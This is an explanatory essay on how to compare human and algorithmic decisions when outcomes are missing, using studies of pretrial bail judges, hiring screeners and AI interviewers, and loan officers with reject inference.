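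On average, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The published abstract gives the same two figures.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%.

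By these estimates, releasing every defendant would increase the amount of misconduct, although the paper says it would lower the misconduct rate. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among them was 15.9%, which works out at about 13 cases per 100 defendants. If everyone went free, the estimated rate would be 14.7%, or nearly 15 cases per 100. The 1.2-point difference between the two rates is also only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

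### How much depends on the straight line

Without the random assignment of judges, the data would show almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds, the range of results possible under the most extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes. The share of judges who did worse ranges from zero, if every detained person would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if every detained person would have behaved well. The 90% estimate therefore depends on the random assignment of judges and on the line fitted through their results.

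The line could mislead if the relationship bends as release rates approach 100%, because there may be few judges in that range to reveal the bend. A version of the method that allows for some bending put the misconduct rate among people the algorithm recommended releasing at 12.8% instead of 13.8%, which makes the judges look worse by comparison. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm would disappear if the estimates for the algorithm were about 2.4 percentage points too low.

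A stricter check follows the line only up to the most lenient judge's release rate at each cutoff and applies worst-case bounds to the remaining defendants. Under this check, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result barely changes because, at the lower cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everybody, which left few outcomes to guess. Some of those 100% release rates may be partly due to chance, since a judge with a small caseload could easily have detained nobody in a low-risk group. Even so, the extrapolation looks fairly safe in this city, though it would be much less safe in a court where every judge detains a third of defendants.

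The judges' results were also fairly stable, which luck alone would not produce. If a judge did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period, the predicted gap in the second half is about 0.7 points, after adjusting for noise in the first half.

### Were the judges trying to do something else?

The comparison assumes that, at a given release rate, the judge's only aim is low misconduct. This assumption is more reasonable here than in most courts, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They may still have had other aims, and Angelova and colleagues tested several.

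Judges might have tolerated missed court dates to prevent serious crime, so the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

Judges might instead have preferred to release certain kinds of people. Within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. But judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller disparities, so it's unlikely that the others were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

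These tests would miss a goal that matters more for some defendants than for others in the same group. A judge might release a father who would lose his job if detained, and detain a slightly safer man who has no job. The study would count this as a mistake, and it would be one under the city's rules, but the judge may have predicted both men's behavior accurately.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan approached the question differently, using 758,027 pretrial decisions from New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization." Roughly, these judges' choices don't fit any consistent way of weighing the risks of release against the harms of detention. This suggests that unusual goals can't explain all the apparent mistakes. The 32% doesn't contradict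 the 90%, because it is a minimum and comes from another city.

Money bail is a more serious complication. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city often set a sum that defendants had to pay to be released, and the study counts anyone who didn't pay as detained. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore reflect which defendants could pay. The judges whom the study classed as low-skill set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the others and did particularly badly when they used it. Judges are still responsible for choosing a method that depends on the defendant's ability to pay, but a bad result from that method isn't quite the same as a bad prediction.

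### When private information helps

Judges see things that the algorithm doesn't use, which economists call private information. In this city, the report on each defendant also mentioned matters such as homelessness, mental illness and threats to other people.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' extra information helped by building a model that predicted their decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. They then compared the judges with this model. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that the extra information improved their decisions. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have done better by following their usual patterns and ignoring the information the algorithm lacked.

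Some of what distracted the low-skill judges had nothing to do with the defendant. After a hearing for another person who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed.

The study's "high-skill" label is generous, however, because it covers any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, which could include a judge who probably did do worse. As a group, these judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's rates were 3.5 points above. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court couldn't identify its best judges by counting their overrides.

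### Randomizing the advice in Dane County

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge there chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided without them in the rest.

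The published analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, from about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version gives the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the PSA:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives signature bond** | 510 | 195 |
| **Judge sets cash bail** | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 cases, or 30%. In 195 of these, the defendant got a signature bond and the researchers could see what happened. In the other 89, nobody knows what the defendant would have done with a signature bond. (Some of these people paid the bail and went free, but they might have behaved differently without money at stake.)

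### Why the trial can measure the effect of advice

The trial can show whether seeing the PSA changed the number of people the judge gave cash bail unnecessarily, but not the number itself, because it doesn't show how people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the same share of each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, which is correct and visible, or gets cash bail, which is unnecessary and invisible. The two shares add up to the same total in both groups, so if one is higher when the judge sees the PSA, the other must be lower by the same amount:

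> change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

(The published paper and D’Amour's commentary both drop the minus sign at this step, although the paper's final formula is right.)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who commit no crime and 150 who do. With it, the figures are 620 and 140. Showing the judge the PSA therefore prevents 10 harmful releases and 20 unnecessary cash bails, even though nobody knows how many unnecessary cash bails either group had.

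This reasoning needs two further conditions. First, the advice must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if the judge told defendants their scores. Second, seeing the PSA in one case must not change how the judge decides later cases. A judge who learned to assess defendants as the PSA does would do so in both groups, and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first-arrest cases to make such carryover less likely.

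Showing the judge the PSA increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but had no significant effect on the judge's errors overall. Following it seems to have caused roughly as many mistakes as it prevented.

### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

The judge made every decision in the trial, so the researchers had to work out how the PSA would have done alone. Cases where the judge and the PSA agreed don't affect the comparison, and the researchers could score the 195 disagreements whose outcomes are visible. That leaves the 89 people who would have received a signature bond under the PSA but did not get one from the judge.

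The researchers calculated the result under the best and worst assumptions about such people. In the simplest version, D’Amour explains, the distance between the two extremes is:

> width of the range = (1 + cost of an unnecessary detention) × share of cases the human detains and the algorithm would release

Errors here are weighted relative to a harmful release, and in Dane County "detention" means cash bail. If the two errors are equally bad, the range is about 19 percentage points wide (2 × 9.4%). The 9.4% is doubled because each hidden case could favor either side. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the trial's two groups, since each provides outcomes for people whom the PSA would release.

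Even a range this wide can show whether the judge or the PSA made fewer errors, if one of them was right in enough of the visible disagreements. With these counts, and with both errors equally bad, the judge would have made fewer errors than the PSA if fewer than 53 of the 195 people had committed a new crime, even if the PSA had been right about all 89 hidden cases.

In the actual results, the PSA would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in harmful releases. For new crimes, the judge is clearly ahead overall only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release, so the result is inconclusive if the two are equally bad. For violent crimes, a ratio of 0.35 is enough to put the judge ahead. The PSA was not clearly ahead at any ratio.

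The paper's abstract says that replacing the judge with the algorithm yields "worse classification performance". That claim is too strong for new crimes, where the evidence mostly shows that the PSA was harsher. The discussion section is more careful, saying that the PSA alone "may underperform", and the paper describes its results as an illustration of the method because only interim data were available.

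The study also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, on the same cases using the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3 is now an old model and had only a dozen facts about each person, so this result is weak evidence of what current AI could do with a full case file.

### How both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm tended to do worse than a judge. The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

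| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The city's own risk score | The PSA |
| Cases in which it recommends the harsher option | About 16% | About 36% |
| Human side | 62 judges who saw the score | A judge with and without the score |
| Strictness | Algorithm adjusted to match each judge | Algorithm and judge each keep their own |
| Measure | Misconduct among people released | Both kinds of error, across all cases |
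| Missing outcomes | Estimated by comparing judges | Left as a range |

The difference in strictness could be enough to reverse the result. Consider 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would commit misconduct if released:

| | Released | Harmful releases | Unnecessary detentions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm, matched to the judge | 750 | 135 | 135 | 270 |
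| Algorithm, at its own cutoff | 640 | 105 | 215 | 320 |

The algorithm ranks people better than the judge does, so it would outperform the judge in Angelova and colleagues' comparison. But at its own cutoff it detains too many people and makes more errors in total than the judge, so it could do worse in Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison. Something like this may have happened in Dane County, where the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge, deciding alone, set it for 25%.

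The measures differ too, though this matters less once the release rates match, because every harmful release avoided is then also an unnecessary detention avoided. (The 2024 version of the Dane County paper says that Angelova and colleagues measured the "false negative rate". That is the share of would-be offenders who go free, which is 60% for the judge in the table. They measured misconduct among those released, which is 20%.)

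The judge's skill may also matter. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge as deciding cases with and without the PSA. If one judge handled most of the cases, that judge could have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

The Dane County analysis could not show whether the PSA or the judge was better if the PSA recommended cash bail only as often as the judge imposed it. Researchers could still apply the method, which works for any rule they can apply to the case files, but the range of possible results would be too wide. At equal release rates, for every person whom only the judge would release, there is another whom only the algorithm would release. Disagreements with hidden outcomes would therefore be as numerous as those with visible outcomes, and extreme assumptions about the hidden ones could always put either side ahead. The Dane County researchers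 could reach a conclusion without guessing at missing outcomes largely because the PSA was so much harsher than the judge. To find out which is better at judging risk, researchers need either an assumption like Angelova and colleagues' straight line or a court willing to release some of the people its judges would detain.

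## Exceptions chosen by one side: hiring

Courts are unlikely to release defendants at random, but employers have more freedom to experiment. One large company used a coin toss to decide when its algorithm could override its recruiters. Most evidence about hiring, however, comes from settings where an algorithm scores the applicants and a manager sees the scores but can hire anyone. The only disagreements on record are then the ones the manager chose to create.

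### Three reasons for the same exception

Suppose a test rates applicants green (best), yellow or red, and a manager hires a yellow applicant and not a green one. The personnel records look the same whether the manager learned something good about the yellow applicant in an interview, the green applicant took a job elsewhere, or the manager misjudged them both.

In a hypothetical set of 100 exceptions of this kind, the manager has good information about 30 applicants, and 60% of them (18) stay in the job for six months. The other 70 are ordinary yellow applicants, hired either by mistake or because no green applicant would take the job, and 40% of them (28) stay. In total, 46 of the 100 stay, whereas half of green applicants would.

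| Manager knew something good | Green applicants had gone elsewhere | Manager was mistaken | Hires who stay | Effect of overriding the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 46 | 3 more stay |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 46 | 1 fewer stays |
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 46 | 4 fewer stay |

The last column compares the manager's choices with hiring a green applicant whenever one was available. In the first row, the manager really overrode the test only 30 times, and 18 of those hires stayed, compared with an expected 15. A firm that compared the 46% with the 50% for green applicants would think badly of this manager, even though the manager never made a mistake.

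### Comparing managers instead of hires

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this problem by comparing managers. Their data came from 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The median worker in these jobs left after 99 days. An online test scored each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired 91,319 people from about 403,000 applicants.

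Introducing the test made hires stay about a quarter longer, so the scores contained useful information. Among hires who had left, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. But these averages can't show whether a particular yellow hire was a mistake, since the manager may have picked the best of the yellow applicants.

A manager with useful private information should make more exceptions than others and end up with better hires. A manager who is biased, or too confident in first impressions, also makes more exceptions but ends up with worse hires. If the managers who make the most exceptions get the worst results from similar applicants, bias or error must explain at least some of the exceptions. This comparison uses everyone a manager hired, so it doesn't require knowing why each exception happened or who would otherwise have got the job.

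Hoffman and colleagues measured exceptions within each pool of applicants, meaning those whom one manager was considering at one location in one month:

> exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ highest total possible in that pool

Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager passed over seven greens for that yellow, which counts as 7 exceptions. The maximum is 60, from hiring four reds ahead of 15 better-scoring applicants each, so the exception rate is 7/60, or about 12%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from seeming to override the scores often just because few green applicants applied. The average rate was 22%.

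At the same location, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed roughly 6% to 7% less time. With every control included, the estimate is 5.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 11%. This is fairly good evidence that managers who make more exceptions make worse hires, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

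The pattern is similar across locations. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This is weaker evidence that managers judged badly, because a test would also add little where managers chose well without it.

Managers might have been accepting shorter tenure in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain.

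None of this shows that firms should ban exceptions. No manager in the study was required to follow the test, so the study doesn't show how managers would have done under that rule. It compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and those fewer exceptions may have been good ones.

### The missing job offers

The main weakness, which Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant declines an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager never chose to make one.

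This could happen often. In the average pool, 48% of applicants were green and managers hired 19% of all applicants, so managers could have filled every job with green applicants only if about two in five of them accepted. The study also treats people as available for up to four months after they apply, and a good applicant may well have another job by then.

Comparing managers reduces this problem. The average manager hired from 18 pools, so bad luck in one month should mostly even out, and managers at the same location face similar competition from other employers. The problem remains if some managers keep losing green applicants, perhaps because they are slow to reply. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, but this is only mildly reassuring, because too few of those applicants may have wanted the job.

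A more direct check uses applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. If managers make exceptions for good reasons, the people they hired first should stay longer than the people they passed over. The opposite happened:

| Hired first, as an exception | Passed over and hired later | How much longer the passed-over group stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Green | 4% |
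| Red | Green | 14% |
| Red | Yellow | 12% |

The 4% could easily be due to chance, and it concerns the most common kind of exception. Managers hired between three and four yellow applicants for every red one, based on the paper's averages. The check therefore gives decent evidence against hiring red applicants over better-scoring ones, but little evidence about hiring yellow ones.

The passed-over applicants are also a selected group, because they were still looking for work and someone eventually hired them. The check makes the managers' decisions look better than they were if the best green applicants had already found other jobs, and worse if managers later came back only for the most promising of those they had passed over.

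### A coin toss for an interview

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied an experiment in which recruiters didn't choose the exceptions. A large company used an algorithm to score about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs. The algorithm approved about 800 applicants, those with an estimated chance of at least 10% of getting a job offer. The company randomly assigned these applicants, with equal probability, to a guaranteed interview or the usual human screening. Those in the first group got an interview even if the human screeners would have rejected them. The interviewers didn't know which candidates the algorithm had selected.

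Under the usual screening, about 50% of the approved applicants got an interview. The guarantee raised this to about 80%, and the rest had withdrawn. With roughly 400 applicants in each group, that is 320 interviews instead of 200. The additional 120 went to people whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. Nobody has to identify these people individually, because with groups of equal size their pass rate follows by subtraction:

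> pass rate of algorithm-only candidates = (offers with the guarantee − offers without it) ÷ (interviews with the guarantee − interviews without it)

The result was 37%, or about 44 additional offers.

The paper's headline result is that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and 18% more likely to accept an offer. The 14% figure compares them with candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. Cowgill writes that most questions about which method is better call for a comparison with candidates whom only the screeners approved, but the 2020 draft has a placeholder where that figure should be.

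The draft also leaves unclear whether the 14% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The candidates approved by both passed about 32% of the time if it is a ratio and about 23% if it is a difference. The results section gives an offer acceptance rate of 87% and describes it as about 15% higher than the control group's average, not 18%.

Doing better than the candidates approved by both is still impressive, since two approvals ought to be a better sign than one. It implies that among applicants the algorithm had approved, the ones the screeners turned down were the stronger group. (This fits awkwardly with another result in the draft, that screeners' ratings of approved applicants did help predict who would pass, at least until the algorithm's score was taken into account.)

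A win rate would have given the opposite impression. About 63% of the candidates whom only the algorithm favored failed the interview, and the screeners who would have rejected them would count as right in those cases. Most candidates fail, so the side that favors rejection usually wins, much as the side that favors release usually wins in bail decisions.

Because the coin toss decided who got the additional interviews, a recruiter's hunch about particular applicants can't explain the result. Candidates whom only the screeners approved were interviewed as usual, so the company had outcomes for both kinds of disagreement. It lacked outcomes only for applicants whom both the screeners and the AI would reject.

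The experiment can't show whether the interviews picked the right people. The company had trained the algorithm on four years of its own applications, counting an application as a success if it led to an offer, and the experiment mostly scored the algorithm by the same standard. If interviewers overrated a certain kind of candidate, the algorithm could do well by sending them more of that kind. But its gains came largely from people with less conventional backgrounds, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and applicants without referrals, so it didn't simply copy the firm's old habits. Cowgill argues that human screeners had been inconsistent enough to let some of these people through, which gave the algorithm examples to learn from.

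Performance on the job is a better test. The programmers whom only the algorithm would have chosen added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code per day. But lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's performance, and 44 offers at an 87% acceptance rate come to only about 38 additional hires.

### Lenient and strict résumé screeners

Firms that won't randomize their decisions may still have something close to a natural experiment. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied a Fortune 500 firm that randomly assigned résumé screeners to applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. As with the bail judges, researchers can observe outcomes for marginal cases because the more lenient screeners passed applicants whom stricter ones would have rejected.

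Suppose a strict and a lenient screener each read 1,000 similar applications. The strict one grants 50 interviews and the lenient one 80. Of the 30 extra interviews, 15 go to applicants with high algorithm scores and lead to three hires, and the other 15 go to low scorers and lead to one. The firm would then get more hires by giving its marginal interviews to high scorers. This comparison assumes that the lenient screener would also have interviewed everyone the strict one did. Cowgill's coin toss could also lead to interviews for applicants whom even lenient screeners would reject, as long as the algorithm approved them.

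Li and colleagues found that following their algorithms' recommendations in marginal cases would raise the share of interviews that end in a hire. Of the people the firm interviewed, 10% received and accepted an offer. Using a different method, Li and colleagues estimate that two of their algorithms would have achieved 25% and 30%. This method gave each applicant who wasn't interviewed the average result of interviewed applicants of the same race, gender and education.

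This shortcut caused problems in the bail studies, but it is safer here because the screeners saw only a résumé, with no cover letter, whereas a judge sees the defendant in court. The screeners could still have noticed something missing from the researchers' data, such as programming skills. The finding that the algorithms would help is therefore more reliable than the claim that they would more than double the firm's success rate.

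The two algorithms also chose very different people. One gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, so that the firm would learn more about people like them, and 23% of its choices were Black or Hispanic. The other picked those with the best predicted chances, and about 5% of its choices were Black or Hispanic, compared with 10% for human screeners. A firm that cares about diversity as well as hiring rates could reasonably prefer the first, despite its lower estimated success rate.

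### An AI that interviews but doesn't decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested an AI that conducts job interviews by phone. A recruitment firm in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, the AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

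| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls this "unusually direct outcome evidence". Neither side chose the cases, and the percentages cover everyone assigned to each interviewer, including the 5% of AI interviews that ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

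The higher offer rate alone is weak evidence, because recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and graded their own interviews in the other group. They may have applied different standards. If they had merely been more generous to the AI's applicants, though, the additional hires should have been worse. But 56% of offers in the AI group led to someone still in the job a month later, compared with 53% in the human group. Although that difference could be chance, it gives no sign of lower standards. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

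The AI may have helped by being more thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the firm's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of those conducted by people.

Among all candidates who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up, those the AI interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. The university's own account, Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, wrongly limits this figure to candidates who started work. About 82% of those who started stayed for a month, whether or not the AI had interviewed them. The AI's advantage came from getting more people into jobs, and there is no sign that they stayed longer once there.

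The group with a choice shows why random assignment mattered. In that group, 78% of applicants chose the AI, and they had lower language and analytical test scores than those who chose a person. If the firm had let everyone choose and then compared the results, the AI's applicants would have been weaker from the start.

This experiment has no disagreement cases, because the AI gathered information and never recommended whom to hire. It supports using an AI interviewer for high-volume, entry-level jobs, but it can't show whether an AI should override recruiters. (After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.)

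### When recruiters copy the AI

Which disagreements appear in a company's records also depends on how readily people defer to the algorithm. Cowgill reports that screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with it on 60% of the applications it had approved that were still active. When screeners were told that the algorithm had approved other applications, they agreed on 85% of them, which reduced the disagreement rate from 40% to 15%.

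What those 15 show depends on which objections the screeners dropped. Suppose that 25 of the original 40 were right, in line with the 63% of algorithm-only candidates who failed their interviews:

| Objections on record | Right | Wrong | Screeners' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, made without seeing the algorithm's choice | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| 15, mostly the best of them | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| 15, a random selection | 9 | 6 | 60% |
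| 15, mostly the worst of them | 6 | 9 | 40% |

The screeners' ability to judge a résumé stays the same throughout. If they object only when they have strong evidence, the remaining disagreements make them look better than they are. If only the stubborn screeners still object, those disagreements could make the whole group look worse than it is. In either case, a company could mistake the 25 objections they dropped for independent support for the algorithm.

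A University of Washington experiment suggests that people can copy an AI almost regardless of what it recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people, recruited online, to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five had similar qualifications, and two of those four were White. The researchers varied how often the simulated AI recommended the White candidates. For high-status jobs, the results were:

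| AI's recommendations | Share favoring White candidates | Participants' estimated chance of favoring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoring White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoring non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The candidates were about equally qualified, so the AI had no good reason to prefer either group, yet participants followed its recommendations whichever group it favored. Their high agreement with the AI is therefore not evidence that it was right. Even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates.

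The participants were paid volunteers who had four minutes per decision and no real job to fill, so professional recruiters might well resist the AI's advice more. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study did, regularly hiring yellow and red applicants while green ones were on the list. A low rate of disagreement could mean that an AI is accurate or that its users have stopped checking. To tell which, researchers need judgments from people who haven't seen its advice.

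## Marginal and average borrowers: credit

When a loan officer approves someone the bank's scoring model would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. These exceptions can be expected to default more often than the bank's other loans, even if the officers choose them perfectly. Managers may mistake the higher default rate for evidence that officers should stop overriding the model.

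This is because disagreements cluster around the threshold. Suppose the officer and the model both refuse anyone they think has more than a 15% chance of default, and their estimates for the same applicant never differ by more than 5 percentage points. They can then disagree only about applicants whom both put between 10% and 20%. Both would approve an applicant with a 2% risk. The applicants they disagree about are marginal cases, who are much riskier than the average borrower.

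### The break-even default rate

The right comparison is with the lender's break-even default rate, at which the profit from borrowers who repay just covers the losses from those who don't:

> break-even default rate = profit on a repaid loan ÷ (profit on a repaid loan + loss on a default)

If a bank earns $1,200 on a $10,000 loan when the borrower repays and loses $6,800 when the borrower defaults, it breaks even at 1,200 ÷ 8,000 = 15%. Suppose its loans turn out like this:

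| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and model both approve | 9,500 | 340 | 3.6% | $914 |
| Officer approves, model would refuse | 500 | 60 | 12% | $240 |
| Whole book | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | $880 |

The loans that the model would have refused defaulted at a rate of 12%, three times that of the whole book. This was still below the break-even rate of 15%, so the officers were right to make them, and the bank earned $120,000 from them. If the model had overridden the officers, the bank's default rate would have fallen to 3.6% and its average profit per loan would have risen to $914, but its total profit would have been $120,000 lower.

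The win rate on disagreements is no better a guide, because most borrowers repay, much as most defendants behave well on release. If only 80% of these 500 borrowers had repaid, the officers would still have won 80% of the disagreements, but the bank would have lost an average of $400 per loan.

The 12% is also an average. If half of the exceptions had a 6% risk of default and the other half 18%, the bank would have earned another $60,000 by refusing the riskier half. The officers' exceptions were worth making as a group, but a better model or officer could have improved on them.

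This calculation assumes that the bank has enough money to make every profitable loan. If an exception uses money that would have gone to a safer customer, the bank should compare the exception with that customer's loan instead. The calculation also covers only one kind of disagreement, because the bank has no repayment record for people the model would have approved but the officer refused.

### When a model's extra approvals look safe

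A lender can start collecting those records by letting the model override its officers' refusals. If these borrowers default less often than the officers' exceptions did, the model seems to have found good customers the officers missed, but differences in price or time between the two groups of loans can also produce a lower default rate.

The model's additional borrowers default at a rate of 10%, compared with 12% for the officers' exceptions, but the model sets lower interest rates for them, so the bank earns only $600 on each repaid loan. The break-even default rate is then 600 ÷ 7,400, or about 8%, and the bank loses an average of $140 on each of these apparently safer loans. The borrowers may not be safer either, since smaller monthly payments are easier to keep up.

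Time can distort the comparison even more. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a US car lender that divided loan applications between people and an algorithm. For about 12,000 of the loans, all of them somewhat larger than the value of the car, the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues gives the share that had defaulted at different ages:

| Months since the loan began | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
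|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in default | 3.5% | 7.1% | 12.1% | 17.1% | 21.3% |

If a lender compared a new model's loans after one year with its officers' loans after three, the model's loans would appear six times safer even if both groups of loans were equally risky.

Following both groups for the same time removes this error, but a short period can hide a real difference. One group of loans in the study was just below a size limit that the lender had set for its human underwriters. The algorithm's loans in this group had almost the same default rate as the humans' after 12 months. After 36 months, it was about 9 points lower. (The 2021 slides give 8 points, which leaves out the 1.2-point gap already present among loans of similar size.)

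### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Most lenders estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, rather than lending to some of them to find out. They need these estimates both to build a scoring model and to test it, because data on accepted borrowers include few of the riskiest applicants the model will have to score.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested the common methods on small loans in Spain by a company called Monedo. They had something that few researchers get, a sample of 1,967 applications that Monedo had approved at random. They could therefore build a model with each method and check it on people who resembled the whole pool of applicants. The last column shows what share of borrowers would have fallen at least three months behind if the lender had approved the 20% to 40% of applicants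 whom the model rated safest:

| Treatment of refused applicants | What it assumes | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Accepted borrowers are a good enough guide | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff: label each one good or bad with a model built on accepted loans | The same patterns hold among refused applicants | 24.6% |
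| Parceling: label a share of each score band as bad | The analyst can guess how much riskier refused applicants are than accepted ones with the same score | 24.0% |
| Reweighting: count accepted borrowers more if they resemble refused ones | The recorded data explain who got a loan | 23.5% |
| Heckman model: estimate approval and default together | The analyst can model how hidden reasons for approval relate to default | 23.8% |
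| Bias-aware self-learning: label only selected refused applicants | The model can label these few reliably | 22.1% |

Counting all refused applicants as bad did much worse than ignoring them. The hard cutoff, parceling, reweighting and the Heckman model all came within a percentage point of ignoring refused applicants. Bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, did best. It skips refused applicants who are very unlike any accepted borrower, because the model's guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are so similar that they would add little. The 1.8-point improvement is useful, but it comes from a single lender.

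Which method works best can depend on how often people override the model. Reweighting and the hard cutoff rely on the lender's data explaining its past decisions. This fails if, for example, an officer refuses people because of a court judgment that the model doesn't take into account. The Heckman model allows for hidden reasons like this, but it does badly when approval and default are very closely related, as they are when the old scoring model was accurate. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the Heckman model beat their own method only when people overrode more than about a fifth of the scoring model's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the same ranking may not apply at a bank whose officers often intervene.

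Kozodoi and colleagues found that missing outcomes caused even more harm when they tested models than when they built them. In their simulation, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that 1.4% of a model's approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. Their remedy assigns each refused applicant a random outcome, with the odds set by an existing risk score, and then tests the model on all applicants, repeating this many times and averaging the results. On Monedo's data, it cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The existing scores don't have to be very accurate for this to help, since even a rough guess about refused applicants is usually better than leaving them out.

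### What a random sample adds

Nobody could have measured these errors at Monedo without the randomly approved loans. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo's past acceptance rate was 20% to 40%, according to the paper. If it was 30%, about 78% of loans to refused applicants would have gone bad, since 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 78% is about 66%. Counting every refused applicant as a bad borrower would then be wrong for more than one in five of them.

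Lending to a random sample of applicants also shows how default rates rise with a model's risk score, including at scores where the lender normally refuses everyone. The lender can then find the score at which the default rate crosses break-even. This method works even if officers had unrecorded reasons for their refusals, because loans in the sample are assigned at random.

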